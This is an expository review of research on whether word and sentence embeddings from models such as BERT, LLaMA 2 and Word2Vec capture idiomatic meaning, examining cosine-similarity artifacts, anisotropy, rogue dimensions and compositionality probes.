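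Evidence in the other direction comes from *Anatomy of an Idiom* (Gomes, 2025), a study of Google's generative model Gemma 2, in the version with about 2 billion parameters. Gomes compared "That was a piece of cake" with "That was easy", using the vector at the last word of each sentence instead of an average, since Gemma 2 is a left-to-right model like GPT. Gomes also compared "That was easy" with versions of the idiom that had one word swapped for a close neighbour, such as "slice" for "piece" or "cupcake" for "cake". By the fourth layer, the original idiom had a cosine of about 0.6 with "That was easy", while the altered versions stayed below about 0.45. Gomes reports that this example is representative of all the idioms in the study.

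So in Gemma 2, the idiom's vector contains some of the idiom's meaning that the vector of a nearly identical literal phrase lacks. The study doesn't show how common this is, because it included an idiom and its altered versions only if there was a clear gap of this kind.

Gomes also asked a different question from Garcia and colleagues. Gomes held the paraphrase fixed and found that "piece of cake" is closer to "easy" than "slice of cake" is. Garcia and colleagues held the idiom fixed and found that "wet blanket" is closer to "damp cloak" than to "loser". Both can be true of the same model, because "piece of cake" could be slightly closer to "easy" and still be much closer to "slice of cake". Its vector would then contain the idiomatic meaning but mostly reflect the wording. The four probes can't detect such a shift because they don't measure how close "damp cloak" is to "loser". If that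 similarity is well below 0.77 in BERT, then the vector for "wet blanket" contains some of its idiomatic meaning.

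## Is vector similarity a fair test of idiomatic meaning?

In multilingual BERT, "wet blanket" has a cosine similarity of 0.91 with "damp cloak" and 0.77 with "loser". These scores may not show how well BERT represents the idiom, because other factors can also raise or lower a cosine. Two sentences can have a high cosine because they share most of their words. Two unrelated phrases can have one because nearly all of a model's vectors point in roughly the same direction, or because a few very large coordinates dominate the result. He and colleagues designed their study with these problems in mind.

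### Sentences that share most of their words

Suppose a sentence has n words, and their vectors all have length 1 and are at right angles to one another. Replacing k of the words brings in k new vectors, at right angles to all the others. Each sentence vector is the average of its n word vectors. In the inner product of the two averages, every shared word contributes 1/n² and every other pair of words contributes 0, which makes (n − k)/n² in total. Each average has a squared length of 1/n, so the product of the two lengths is also 1/n. Dividing gives

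cos = (n − k) / n

The English naturalistic sentences in He and colleagues average about 23 words. Replacing two of those words gives a cosine of 21/23, or 0.91. The neutral sentences ("This is an eager beaver") have five words, so replacing two gives 3/5, or 0.60. The calculation doesn't depend on meaning, so a perfect paraphrase and a nonsense phrase get the same value.

Real word vectors are not at right angles. If every two different words have a cosine of c, the result becomes

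cos = 1 − k(1 − c) / (n + n(n − 1)c)

For Word2Vec and GloVe, c is roughly 0.1, so the formula gives 0.98 for the long sentences and 0.74 for the short ones. When He and colleagues replaced compounds with random phrases, Word2Vec's averages were 0.98 and 0.80. So a formula that doesn't use meaning comes close to the measured values.

Whole-sentence cosines are therefore nearly useless for this purpose. In the naturalistic sentences, multilingual BERT's average cosine was 0.992 after replacement with the correct synonym and 0.990 after replacement with a random phrase. He et al. found that longer sentences had higher cosines. With random replacements, the correlation between length and cosine was 0.87 for Word2Vec, 0.82 for BERT and 0.62 for LLaMA 2. They point out that contextual models could in principle avoid this effect, because a nonsensical phrase should change the vectors of the words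 around it. That may partly explain LLaMA 2's lower correlation, but its average cosine after a random replacement was still 0.98.

The same problem occurs outside idiom research. *Embedding Cosine Measures Text Length Before It Measures Homogenization* (2026) shows how known properties of embeddings, including their dependence on text length, can produce an apparent trend over time in a real application.

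Comparing only the vectors of the compound and its replacement removes most of the overlap, but some remains because the formula also applies to two-word phrases. "Ghost town" and "abandoned town" share one of their two words, so their similarity starts from 0.5, while the similarity of "grey matter" and "brain" starts from 0.

### Crowded vectors

Ethayarajh (2019), in *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?*, found that the vectors of ELMo, BERT and GPT-2 are anisotropic in every layer. The usual measure of anisotropy is the average cosine between randomly chosen words:

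A = (1/m) Σ cos(xⱼ, yⱼ)

Here xⱼ and yⱼ are the vectors of the j-th random pair, and m is the number of pairs. If the vectors pointed evenly in all directions, A would be close to 0. Timkey and van Schijndel (2021), in *All Bark and No Bite*, estimated A from 500,000 pairs of words and word pieces from Wikipedia. A was between 0.10 and 0.13 for Word2Vec and GloVe, 0.51 in the eleventh of BERT's twelve layers, and 0.98 in the eleventh layer of XLNet, another model of that period. Later generative models have the problem too. In the Llama models that *Learning to Look at the Other Side* (2025) examined, the average cosine rises sharply in the second layer and then falls.

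Crowding makes high cosines uninformative, but it doesn't necessarily change which of two phrases is closer. Take the vectors (3, 4) and (4, −3), which are at right angles and have a cosine of 0. Add a third coordinate of 10 to both, and the cosine becomes 100/125, or 0.8. More generally, if all the vectors have length L and each gains an extra coordinate of the same size t, every cosine changes to

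cos′ = a + (1 − a) cos, where a = t² / (L² + t²)

A shared offset like this moves all the cosines towards 1 and shrinks the gaps between them, but doesn't change their order. It can therefore explain why BERT's similarities are so high, but not why "damp cloak" comes out above "loser". Spearman correlations also stay the same, because they depend only on order.

### Coordinates that dominate the result

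A coordinate that varies a lot from word to word is more damaging than a constant one. Timkey and van Schijndel write the cosine of vectors u and v as a sum over coordinates, where coordinate i contributes uᵢvᵢ / (‖u‖ ‖v‖). In BERT's eleventh layer, one of the 768 coordinates contributed 88% of the average cosine. They call such coordinates rogue dimensions.

To test whether rogue dimensions also determine which words look similar, they deleted the largest one, recomputed the cosines and correlated them with the originals. In BERT's eleventh layer, the squared correlation was 0.046, so the other 767 coordinates accounted for less than 5% of the variation in the original cosines. In the last layer it was 0.21. For Word2Vec it was 0.998, so no single coordinate mattered much.

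The rogue dimensions also affected the models' predictions less than they affected the cosines. When Timkey and van Schijndel set them to zero in the final layers of GPT-2 and XLNet, the predicted words hardly changed. The mismatch was smaller in BERT. Rogue dimensions often responded strongly to full stops or to the first position in the text, which have little to do with what words mean.

The two Garcia studies and He and colleagues all use BERT's last four layers, where the problem is worst. The remedy that worked best for Timkey and van Schijndel was to standardise each coordinate:

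z = (x − μ) / σ

where μ and σ are the coordinate's mean and standard deviation over a large sample of text. Afterwards, cosines agreed better with human ratings of word similarity in nearly every layer, and the final layers no longer looked worse than the middle ones. Another remedy is to compare ranks instead of raw values. *Anisotropy Decides Cosine vs. Rank Metrics for Text Embeddings* (2026) reports that rank-based measures beat cosine on crowded models because a few coordinates can't take over.

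He and colleagues standardised the top three rogue dimensions in their own data. In the English naturalistic sentences, the similarities between compounds and their synonyms before and after standardisation correlated at 0.97 for English BERT, 0.95 for multilingual BERT and 0.94 for LLaMA 2. Most other conditions were above 0.85, and the lowest value was 0.65, for LLaMA 2 on whole neutral sentences. So rogue dimensions have little influence on which compounds lie close to their synonyms. This may be because compounds are never full stops and rarely start a text, so these dimensions vary less among compounds than among random words.

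The check only compares the ranking of compounds on the synonym probe, though, so it doesn't show whether standardising would make "grey matter" more similar to "brain" than to "silvery material". He et al. call the check preliminary and leave a fuller analysis to future work.

### Random phrases as a baseline

Raw cosine similarities from different embedding models are hard to compare, and conclusions can depend on which model is used. *To What Extent Do Large Language Models Understand Bangla Idioms?* (2026) used embeddings to score paraphrases written by generative models. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash scored highest with OpenAI's embeddings, but Microsoft's much smaller Phi-4-mini had the highest average across the embedding-based measures.

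He and colleagues dealt with this by adding replacements that should score badly. They kept the compounds from the 2021 study, added five random phrases per sentence and increased the word-by-word substitutes from one to five. They also added a second neutral sentence, "This is what an eager beaver is supposed to be", to check whether length and position matter, and it gave results similar to the first. The dataset now had 70 sentences per compound, or 32,200 in all.

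The random phrases match the compounds in frequency. For each compound, the researchers averaged its own frequency and those of its two words in a large web corpus, then looked for another compound with nearly the same average. "Police car", for example, was replaced by "supermarket city". Some replacements are more closely related to the original than intended. The published one for "front man" is "battlefront serviceman", which could pass for a clumsy word-by-word substitute. Such replacements would raise the baseline a little.

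The models range from Word2Vec and GloVe to the 13-billion-parameter version of LLaMA 2. OpenAI's embedding model appears only in the whole-sentence tests because its interface doesn't provide vectors for individual words.

Two new measures use these replacements. Affinity compares two candidates for the same target:

Affinity(P, Q | target) = sim(P, target) − sim(Q, target)

Affinity is positive if the target is closer to P and negative if it is closer to Q. If P is the synonym and Q is the word-by-word substitute, Affinity should be clearly positive for an idiomatic compound. For a literal compound it should be near 0, because both replacements are reasonable.

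Scaled Similarity measures how far a candidate P gets from the random baseline R towards a perfect match:

Scaled Similarity(P | target) = (sim(P, target) − sim(R, target)) / (1 − sim(R, target))

The result is 1 if P's vector points in the same direction as the target's, 0 if P does no better than a random phrase, and negative if it does worse. He et al. average the result over the sentences for each compound.

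If crowding changes every cosine from cos to a + (1 − a) cos, Affinity shrinks by the factor 1 − a, so Affinities look small in crowded models. Scaled Similarity doesn't change, because the factor appears in both its numerator and its denominator and cancels. It therefore removes the effect of a constant offset, but not the effect of a coordinate that varies between words, and He and colleagues acknowledge that neither measure directly addresses rogue dimensions. Scaled Similarity also becomes unstable if the baseline is very high. With a baseline of 0.92, the denominator is 0.08, so a difference of 0.01 in the cosine changes the result by 0.125.

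### "Grey matter"

The sentences for "grey matter" include "Give your grey matter the workout that it needs to stay sharp and focused". The synonym is "brain" and the word-by-word substitute is "silvery material". He and colleagues report these average cosines over the three naturalistic sentences:

| Model | "brain" | "silvery material" | Random phrases | Affinity of "brain" over "silvery material" |
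|---|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe | 0.37 | 0.59 | 0.52 | −0.22 |
| Sentence-BERT (multilingual) | 0.27 | 0.59 | 0.49 | −0.32 |
| BERT (English) | 0.68 | 0.91 | 0.92 | −0.23 |
| BERT (multilingual) | 0.78 | 0.88 | 0.87 | −0.10 |
| LLaMA 2 | 0.81 | 0.69 | 0.68 | 0.12 |

In English BERT, random phrases have a similarity of 0.92 to "grey matter", so the 0.91 for "silvery material" is not evidence that BERT interprets the compound word by word. The low value for "brain" is harder to dismiss, because a random phrase about as frequent as the compound is much closer to "grey matter" than its actual synonym is.

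LLaMA 2 ranks "brain" above "silvery material", which is the right order. The Scaled Similarity of "brain" is (0.81 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68), or about 0.41, while that of "silvery material" is about 0.03, almost exactly at the baseline of 0. The same calculation for English BERT gives about −3 for "brain", but the published value is −1.54. The published values for several other models also don't follow from the rounded cosines. Both values for BERT are far below 0, but the exact size of these scores shouldn't be given much weight.

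LLaMA 2 succeeds only partly. A Scaled Similarity of 0.4 is less than halfway from a random phrase to a perfect match, while "economic aid" reaches 0.84 with "financial assistance". The other fully idiomatic example, "eager beaver", has a Scaled Similarity of only 0.15 with "hard worker". Its cosine with "hard worker" is 0.66, compared with 0.53 for "restless rodent" and 0.60 for random phrases.

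### Results over all the compounds

The averages over all 280 English compounds in naturalistic sentences are much less encouraging than the result for "grey matter". The last two columns give the correlation between human compositionality scores and Affinity, which measures the preference for the synonym over the word-by-word substitute. This correlation should be negative, because the preference should be strongest for idiomatic compounds.

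| Model | Synonym | Word-by-word | Random | Correlation, all compounds | Correlation, no word shared with the synonym |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word2Vec | 0.52 | 0.52 | 0.42 | 0.58 | 0.44 |
| GloVe | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.41 | 0.52 | 0.35 |
| ELMo | 0.71 | 0.76 | 0.67 | 0.55 | 0.44 |
| Sentence-BERT (multilingual) | 0.59 | 0.66 | 0.48 | 0.58 | 0.48 |
| BERT (English) | 0.82 | 0.78 | 0.75 | 0.57 | 0.42 |
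| BERT (multilingual) | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.87 | 0.55 | 0.44 |
| LLaMA 2 | 0.70 | 0.67 | 0.63 | 0.17 | not significant |

In multilingual BERT, a correct synonym, a word-by-word substitute and a random phrase have almost the same average cosine similarity. In LLaMA 2, the synonym's average is only 0.07 higher than that of the random phrases. Every significant correlation has the wrong sign, meaning that the preference for the correct synonym tends to be stronger for literal compounds. In English BERT, "video game" (0.44) and "parking lot" (0.40) have the highest Affinities. The highest-ranked idiomatic compound, "box office", is 53rd, and seven of the ten lowest are idiomatic.

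"Grey matter" is also not typical for LLaMA 2. LLaMA 2's average Affinity over all the compounds is 0.02, with a standard deviation of 0.14. If the values follow a bell curve, about 44% of the compounds are closer to the word-by-word substitute than to the synonym. This is not a serious fault for literal compounds, but the positive correlation means idiomatic compounds are overrepresented among these cases.

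He and colleagues conclude that none of the models captures idiomaticity accurately, that static and contextual models perform comparably, and that no model is clearly better than the others. The last conclusion seems too strong, because LLaMA 2's correlation of 0.17 is far below the 0.51 or more of every other model. LLaMA 2's correlation disappears when the compounds that share a word with their synonym are removed. He and colleagues note that correlations on a smaller set will be weaker and less significant, but the other models' correlations still range from 0.32 to 0.48 on that set.

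The Scaled Similarity of the synonym shows the same difference. It should not correlate with the human scores. On the reduced set the correlation is 0.57 for English BERT and 0.15 for LLaMA 2, so idiomatic compounds are at much less of a disadvantage in LLaMA 2. LLaMA 2 may represent idioms better, or it may do about equally badly on idiomatic and literal compounds when there are no shared words to raise the similarity. The average similarities for the reduced set would help to decide between these explanations, but He and colleagues report only the correlations.

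Sentence-BERT is the best evidence that the failure doesn't depend on using cosine with a model that wasn't built for it, because it was trained to give similar meanings high cosines. Its random baseline of 0.48 is lower than the other BERT models', but the word-by-word substitute still has a higher average similarity than the synonym, and the correlation of 0.58 is as far in the wrong direction as Word2Vec's.

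### Paraphrases that are loose, short or common

Some of the gap between idiomatic and literal compounds may come from the paraphrases, since paraphrases of literal compounds more often repeat a word from the compound. Excluding compounds whose paraphrases do this lowers the correlations in the table above by about 0.1 to 0.2 in most models, but they remain clearly positive.

The quality of the paraphrases is still not controlled. In English BERT, "Dutch courage" has a similarity of 0.94 to its synonym "alcoholic courage", an odd phrase that shares a word with the compound, while "eternal rest" has a similarity of 0.74 to "death", a good paraphrase. Ratings of how well each paraphrase fits its sentence would allow a comparison between equally good ones. He and colleagues say the ultimate test would use the full list of compounds with synonyms that share no words with them, which requires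 new annotation.

The number of words in the paraphrase also affects the cosine. Suppose that any two words in a crowded model have a cosine of 0.5. The average of two word vectors then has a cosine of 0.67 with the average of two unrelated words, but only 0.58 with a single unrelated word, because averaging cancels part of what is particular to each word and leaves more of the direction they all share. The random phrases and word-by-word substitutes always have two words, while "brain", "death" and "loser" have one. On these assumptions, one-word paraphrases score about 0.09 lower for a reason unrelated to idioms. This could explain much of a small gap, but not the 0.24 between "brain" and random phrases in English BERT.

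Word frequency may affect the cosines in the same direction. In *Problems with Cosine as a Measure of Embedding Similarity*, Zhou, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2022) found that BERT cosines understate the similarity of frequent words compared with human ratings. "Brain" is presumably more frequent than "silvery", so its cosine may be too low. He and colleagues don't correct for this, because they matched frequency for the random phrases but not for the synonyms.

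All three problems make models look worse on idioms than they are. They don't affect the word-by-word probe, which doesn't use the paraphrases.

### English-only and multilingual BERT

Two versions of BERT can give opposite answers on that probe. The table shows correlations with the human scores for English compounds in naturalistic sentences:

| Measure | Expected | English BERT | Multilingual BERT |
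|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity to the synonym | about 0 | 0.39 | 0.67 |
| Similarity to one of the compound's words | positive | 0.17 | 0.35 |
| Similarity to the word-by-word substitute | clearly positive | −0.40 | 0.21 |
| Similarity to random phrases | about 0 | −0.58 | −0.22 |
| Scaled Similarity of the word-by-word substitute | positive | 0.19 | 0.36 |
| Affinity of synonym over word-by-word substitute | negative | 0.57 | 0.55 |

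In English BERT, more idiomatic compounds are closer to their word-by-word substitutes, the reverse of what should happen. The correlation between compositionality and similarity is −0.40 for these substitutes, but it is even more negative for random phrases. Idiomatic compounds are therefore closer to almost any two-word replacement, so the −0.40 doesn't show that English BERT favours literal readings of idioms in particular. For example, random phrases have a cosine of 0.92 with both "grey matter" and "eager beaver", compared with 0.76 for "economic aid" and 0.73 for "research lab".

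Correcting for the baseline removes most of the disagreement between the two models. The correlations for Scaled Similarity are positive in both, and those for Affinity are nearly identical. The opposite signs therefore reflect the general arrangement of each model's vectors more than how the models represent idioms. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of training on many languages, because the English model is also the larger version of BERT.

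It is unclear why BERT's vectors for idiomatic compounds should be close to those for random phrases. The vectors may encode how oddly a phrase fits its context. In a sentence about mental exercise, "grey matter" and a nonsensical replacement would then share this property. A classifier could use it to detect idioms, so it might help the classifier probe even though it distorts the similarity probe. None of these experiments tests this explanation directly.

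### Meaning that an average could hide

Cosine similarity weights coordinates by their size, so information held in a few coordinates of ordinary size has almost no effect on it. If a vector has 768 coordinates of equal size and five of them encode whether a phrase has its idiomatic sense, reversing the sign of those five lowers the cosine only from 1 to 1 − 10/768, or 0.987. A linear classifier could still separate the two senses perfectly using only those five coordinates. *Idioms, Probing and Dangerous Things* similarly suggests that contextual models might detect idiomatic usage but miss that the words of an idiomatic compound can't easily be replaced.

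But a yes-or-no signal like this can't encode what a particular idiom means. To show that averaging hides the meaning, someone would have to train a probe to match idioms with their paraphrases and test it on idioms that weren't in its training data.

Averaging causes a more specific problem for LLaMA 2, which processes text from left to right. Its vector for "grey" can't contain the idiomatic sense of "grey matter" because it is computed before the model reaches "matter", but it makes up half of the average if each word is a single piece. In the sentence about the workout, even the vector for "matter" contains nothing about the workout or staying sharp, because those words come later. BERT uses the words on both sides, so the average is a harsher test of LLaMA 2 than of BERT.

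He and colleagues list other ways of pooling, but none uses the last word alone. Gomes used that method and found that "piece of cake" was closer to "easy" than altered versions of the phrase were. Testing the 280 compounds this way would show how much of LLaMA 2's weak overall result comes from the averaging.

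## Do the vectors reflect how idiomatic people judge an expression to be?

People rate "research project" as almost fully literal, "grandfather clock" as intermediate and "gravy train" as almost fully idiomatic. If a model's vectors reflect these judgements, a researcher should be able to compute from them a number for each compound that puts the three in the same order. Researchers were computing such numbers before ELMo and BERT existed, using static embeddings. These matched people's ratings much better than either model did until a 2023 study found a way to get comparable results from BERT.

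### From vectors to a predicted score

*Unsupervised Compositionality Prediction of Nominal Compounds* (Cordeiro, Villavicencio and colleagues, 2019) gives the most thorough account of the standard method. A program first joins every occurrence of a compound in the training text into one word, so that "gravy train" becomes "gravy_train". The embedding model then learns one vector for "gravy_train" from the contexts of the phrase, and separate vectors for "gravy" and "train" from their other uses.

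The researcher next combines the two word vectors. In an English compound the second word is the head, which normally names the kind of thing (a clock, a project), and the first word is the modifier:

combined = β · v(head) / ‖v(head)‖ + (1 − β) · v(modifier) / ‖v(modifier)‖

β is a number between 0 and 1 that sets the weight of the head. Dividing each vector by its length keeps the more frequent word from dominating, because frequent words tend to have longer vectors. The predicted score is the cosine between the compound's own vector and the combination:

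score = cos( v(compound), combined )

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the vector for "gravy" is (1, 0, 0) and the vector for "train" is (0, 1, 0). With β = 1/2, their combination is (0.5, 0.5, 0). If "gravy_train" occurs mostly near words about money, its vector might be (1, 1, 4), and its cosine with the combination would be 0.33. If "research" and "project" had the same vectors as "gravy" and "train", and "research_project" were (2, 2, 1), the cosine would be 0.94. The method would then rank "research project" as more compositional than "gravy train", as people do. Finally, the method computes the Spearman correlation between the predicted and human scores for the whole list. In the basic version, with β fixed at 1/2, the human scores are used only in this last step.

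Joining the words is necessary because the usual static vector for "gravy train" would otherwise be the average of the vectors for "gravy" and "train". That average points in the same direction as their sum, so every compound would score about 1.

### The results to beat

Reddy and colleagues tried an early version of this on their 90 compounds in 2011. Their vectors recorded how strongly each word was associated with 10,000 frequent words in the surrounding text. Adding the two words' vectors, with weights of 0.6 for the first and 0.4 for the second, gave a correlation of 0.71 with the human scores. Multiplying the vectors coordinate by coordinate gave 0.65.

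Cordeiro and colleagues built 228 embedding models per language and tested them on 180 compounds each in English, French and Portuguese. The best correlations with people's ratings were 0.73 for English, 0.70 for French and 0.60 for Portuguese. A version of Word2Vec did best in English, and vectors based on word counts did best in the other two languages. On the 90 compounds from 2011 alone, the best correlation was 0.81. Because they had picked the best models after seeing the scores, Cordeiro and colleagues also tested the best English model on 100 compounds they had set aside, and the correlation was again 0.73.

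Choosing the most favourable β separately for each compound barely improved on weighting the two words equally, scoring 0.730 rather than 0.726 in English. Using only one of the words lowered the score to 0.56 for the head and 0.68 for the modifier.

One expert rated the Portuguese compounds twice, a month apart, and the two sets of ratings had a correlation of 0.77. Cordeiro and colleagues treat this as a rough ceiling for the models' correlations with human ratings in Portuguese, where the best model reached 0.60.

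People tend to give higher compositionality scores to more frequent compounds, so frequency is a simple baseline for the vectors. Its correlation with the human scores was 0.31 and 0.38 in the two English sets that Cordeiro and colleagues added, and 0.60 in French. The correlation for the French vectors is only about 0.1 higher.

The best English result, a rank correlation of 0.7, also doesn't show that the vectors capture fine differences in idiomaticity, such as the one between "grandfather clock" and "zebra crossing". A model that correctly split the compounds into a more literal half and a more idiomatic half, but ordered each half at random, would have an expected correlation of 0.75 with the human ranking.

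### ELMo and BERT do worse

Nandakumar, Baldwin and Salehi (2019), in *How Well Do Embedding Models Capture Non-compositionality?*, compared static and contextual embeddings on three sets of English expressions. They measured agreement with Pearson correlation, which depends on the actual values and not only on their order. The table shows the results for the standard method, the cosine between the expression and the sum of its two words:

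| Model | 90 compounds (2011) | 90 compounds (2016) | 144 adjective–noun pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word2Vec, joined words | 0.63 | 0.58 | 0.43 |
| fastText, joined words | 0.22 | 0.46 | 0.37 |
| ELMo, expression on its own | 0.34 | 0.42 | 0.25 |
| ELMo, expression in sentences | 0.39 | 0.46 | 0.30 |
| BERT, expression on its own | 0.30 | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| BERT, expression in sentences | 0.31 | 0.09 | 0.16 |

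Word2Vec beat both contextual models on all three sets, and context added at most 0.05. One exception was "snail mail", whose score BERT predicted perfectly even though it was an extreme outlier for the other models.

The comparison favours Word2Vec, though, because Nandakumar and colleagues trained it on a Wikipedia dump in which they had joined each expression into a single word, so it had a separate vector for nearly all of them. ELMo and BERT got at most 25 sentences per expression, from the Brown corpus. That corpus is about a million words of American English printed in 1961, so it can have few examples of "gravy train" and none of "web site". fastText also had the joined words, but it builds vectors from sequences of letters, so its vector for "closeshave" probably depends a good deal on "close" and "shave". That may be why it did worse than Word2Vec.

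Nandakumar and colleagues also predicted compositionality by measuring how close each compound was to paraphrases people had given for it. BERT did far better this way, with a correlation of 0.60 on the 2016 compounds. But in the synonym probe, the same kind of correlation counts as a fault, so this method in effect predicts how idiomatic a compound is from how badly BERT represents that compound.

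Garcia and colleagues (2021), who collected the token-level ratings, adapted the standard method to contextual models. They hoped that the sentence would lead the model to link a compound's two words without anyone joining them in advance. They compared each compound's vector in a sentence with the sum of the vectors for its words, each run through the model alone. For English BERT, the similarity between the two had a correlation of 0.16 with the human scores, while ELMo, DistilBERT and Sentence-BERT showed no significant correlation. Comparing the compound in a sentence with the compound on its own raised BERT's correlation to 0.37, about the same as frequency alone achieves. In Portuguese, no unmodified model exceeded 0.27.

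One possible reason, which Miletić and Schulte im Walde suggest in their 2024 survey, is that BERT has no dedicated vector for each compound. Garcia and colleagues had tested this by learning a single vector for each compound from up to 500 contexts and inserting it into BERT. This raised the result on the standard comparison from 0.16 to 0.33, still far below Word2Vec's, but lowered the 0.37 to 0.28.

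### Searching BERT's settings

All these experiments depend on choices about layers, pooling and which vectors to compare. Miletić and Schulte im Walde (2023), in *A Systematic Search for Compound Semantics in Pretrained BERT Architectures*, tried 41,496 combinations of these choices on the 280 English compounds. They used the base version of BERT without further training, and sentences from a web corpus of 9.6 billion words.

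For each sentence, they extracted five vectors: the modifier, the head, the whole compound (the two words pooled), the context (all the other words pooled) and BERT's start marker. They compared these vectors in 19 ways. They also varied the layers used (91 runs of consecutive layers), whether vectors were averaged or summed, the minimum sentence length (two settings) and the number of sentences per compound (10, 100 or 1,000). They tried both averaging the scores of individual sentences and merging all of a compound's occurrences into one vector before scoring.

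The best combination had a correlation of 0.706 with the human scores, close to the 0.726 that Cordeiro and colleagues got from static vectors on 180 of the same compounds. The worst had −0.649. The average over all the combinations was about 0.14. Some choices made almost no difference and others decided the outcome:

| Choice | Best correlation with that choice |
|---|---|
| 10 sentences per compound | 0.622 |
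| 100 sentences per compound | 0.689 |
| 1,000 sentences per compound | 0.706 |
| Averaging / summing vectors | 0.706 / 0.706 |
| Score per sentence / one merged vector per compound | 0.706 / 0.699 |
| First layer alone | 0.706 |
| Last four layers together | 0.248 |

The best setting still reached 0.62 with only 10 sentences per compound, so the small number of example sentences can't fully explain BERT's poor results in 2019. The last four layers, which Garcia and colleagues used, had a lower best score than any other layer combination.

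The choice of what to compare mattered at least as much. All the strongest settings compared the compound or its words with the context. In the best one, the researchers took the vector c for the context and computed its cosine with the modifier m and with the head h, then combined the two:

score = cos(c, m) + cos(c, h) + cos(c, m) · cos(c, h)

This works because the words of a literal compound are related in meaning to the words around them. "Health" and "insurance" are related to the other words in a sentence about medical bills, but "gravy" and "train" have little in common with the words in a sentence about lucrative contracts.

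The standard comparison of a compound with its parts can't work in the same way here, because the compound's vector is made from those parts. If the two word vectors have equal length and a cosine of k with each other, the cosine between their average and either of them is

√((1 + k) / 2)

so the result depends only on how similar "gravy" and "train" are to each other. With "gravy_train", Word2Vec has a separate record of where the phrase occurs. In BERT the context vector can supply this missing information.

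The 0.706 comes from comparing first-layer vectors, which are still close to the words' general meanings, with the words around them. It therefore isn't evidence that BERT's vector for "gravy train" contains the information that the phrase is idiomatic. Older idiom detectors, which didn't use BERT, looked for the same mismatch between a phrase and its context. Running this comparison with static word vectors would show how much BERT contributes, but the search didn't include it.

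Researchers also need the human scores to tell which settings work and which rank the compounds backwards. Comparing the context with the start marker gave a correlation of −0.649, so reversing that ranking would predict the scores almost as well as the best setting, which reached 0.706. Miletić and Schulte im Walde chose the best setting on the same 280 compounds that they report, with no held-out set like the one Cordeiro and colleagues used, so 0.706 is probably slightly too high. The five best settings all reached 0.706 and differ only in details, so the result isn't a fluke.

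BERT's vectors matched people's judgments better for compounds whose head has few senses. Among the 20% of compounds with the least ambiguous heads, the correlation averaged 0.30 across all settings, about twice the overall average. The match was also better for compounds whose heads are rare or occur in few other compounds. Miletić and Schulte im Walde suggest that BERT learns a word's meaning more easily when its uses are less varied.

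*A Psycholinguistic Analysis of BERT's Representations of Compounds* (2023), from the same conference, also found moderate agreement between BERT and human intuitions about how far a compound's meaning can be recovered from its parts. But the higher layers matched those intuitions best in that study, so the first layer's advantage may be specific to the comparison with context.

None of these experiments used a large generative model. The nearest evidence is LLaMA 2's weak correlation of 0.29 with people's judgments on the word-by-word probe. But that probe used the averaged vectors and last layers that work badly for BERT, and no one would have predicted BERT's 0.706 from its result on the same probe.

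### Ratings for individual sentences

Type-level scores can't show whether a model's vectors follow changes in idiomaticity from one sentence to another, so Garcia and colleagues used their token-level ratings, 8,725 in English and 5,091 in Portuguese. These ratings agreed closely with type-level scores in both languages, with a correlation of 0.90 in Portuguese. The agreement was weaker within narrower groups, with correlations of 0.71 among idiomatic English compounds and 0.66 among literal ones. People therefore agree on which compounds are idiomatic and which are literal, but the order within each group is less certain.

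The scores of some compounds change with context. "Firing line" scored 1.25 where it meant a position in which someone faces criticism and 2.7 where it referred to an armed conflict. The Portuguese "céu aberto" (literally "open sky") scored 1.2 in descriptions of open-air shopping centres and 3 in a sentence about wolves fighting in the open.

Garcia and colleagues tested whether the models' vectors change in step with human ratings by comparing the three sentences for each compound in pairs. For each pair, they measured how far apart the ratings of the compound, head and modifier were, and how similar the model's sentence vectors were. They correlated these two measures across each compound's three pairs, then averaged the correlations over all the compounds. If the vectors reflected the ratings, the average would be clearly negative, because sentences with very different ratings should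 have less similar vectors. In English, the averages were −0.07 for BERT, 0.01 for ELMo and 0.02 for GloVe.

With only three pairs, a Spearman correlation can take just four values (1, 0.5, −0.5 and −1), and random rankings would average 0 with a standard deviation of 0.71. The models' standard deviations were between 0.69 and 0.73, so their results are indistinguishable from chance. Garcia and colleagues conclude that the vectors do not capture the nuances that annotators perceive.

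But the ratings of most compounds varied little between sentences. For 86% of the English compounds, the average ratings of the three sentences had a standard deviation below 0.6. Going by the data of Cordeiro and colleagues, individual ratings of an English compound typically have a standard deviation of about 1.2, so an average of ten ratings is uncertain by about 0.4. Even three sentences with the same meaning would therefore get noticeably different averages. Much of the variation the models failed to match was probably noise, and this test couldn't have detected a modest ability to follow real shifts.

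The results were more encouraging for "brick wall" and "gold mine", whose sentences, unlike those for most compounds, mix literal and idiomatic uses. For both, BERT's vectors for two idiomatic uses had a cosine similarity of 0.83, while those for an idiomatic and a literal use had 0.68 ("brick wall") and 0.70 ("gold mine"). This fits the success of classifiers at separating literal from idiomatic uses. However, the vectors that varied most between sentences were for compounds such as "big wig" and "grass root", which had the same sense throughout, so a large change in BERT's vector is not a reliable sign of a change in idiomaticity. Garcia and colleagues plan to add more sentences with ambiguous compounds, which would make the test much stronger.

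## Where in the network and in the vector is the information held?

Information about idioms could be concentrated in some of BERT's layers, in some coordinates of a vector, or in a property of the whole vector, such as its length. The choice of layer can matter a great deal. In the search by Miletić and Schulte im Walde, BERT's first layer gave a correlation of 0.71 with human ratings, while its last four layers gave only 0.25.

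### Direction and length

The vectors (3, 4, 0) and (6, 8, 0) point in the same direction, but their lengths, or norms, are 5 and 10. Their cosine similarity is 1, the same as for two identical vectors. If BERT marked idiomatic uses with shorter vectors, probes based on cosine similarity would not detect this, but a classifier given the raw coordinates could.

Klubička and Kelleher (2022), in *Probing with Noise*, developed a way to test whether a vector's length or its direction carries a given kind of information. They train a classifier on the original vectors, then again on vectors with the length, the direction or both randomized. To randomize the length, they rescale the vector to a random length within the range found in the data. To randomize the direction, they replace every coordinate with a random number and rescale the result to the original length. For example, randomizing the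 length of (3, 4, 0) might give (6, 8, 0), and randomizing its direction might give (0, −3, 4). If the classifier still beats chance without the original direction, and drops to chance once the length is randomized as well, then the length carries some of the information.

In BERT, vector length carried a little information about words that don't fit their surroundings. When the task was to detect whether two neighbouring words had been swapped, the AUC was 0.94 with the original vectors and 0.56 with only their lengths, where 0.5 is chance. Sentences with swapped words tended to have shorter vectors. Idioms also put words where their ordinary meanings don't fit, so Klubička, Nedumpozhimana and Kelleher expected length to carry some information about idiomatic use too, and tested this in *Idioms, Probing and Dangerous Things* (2023).

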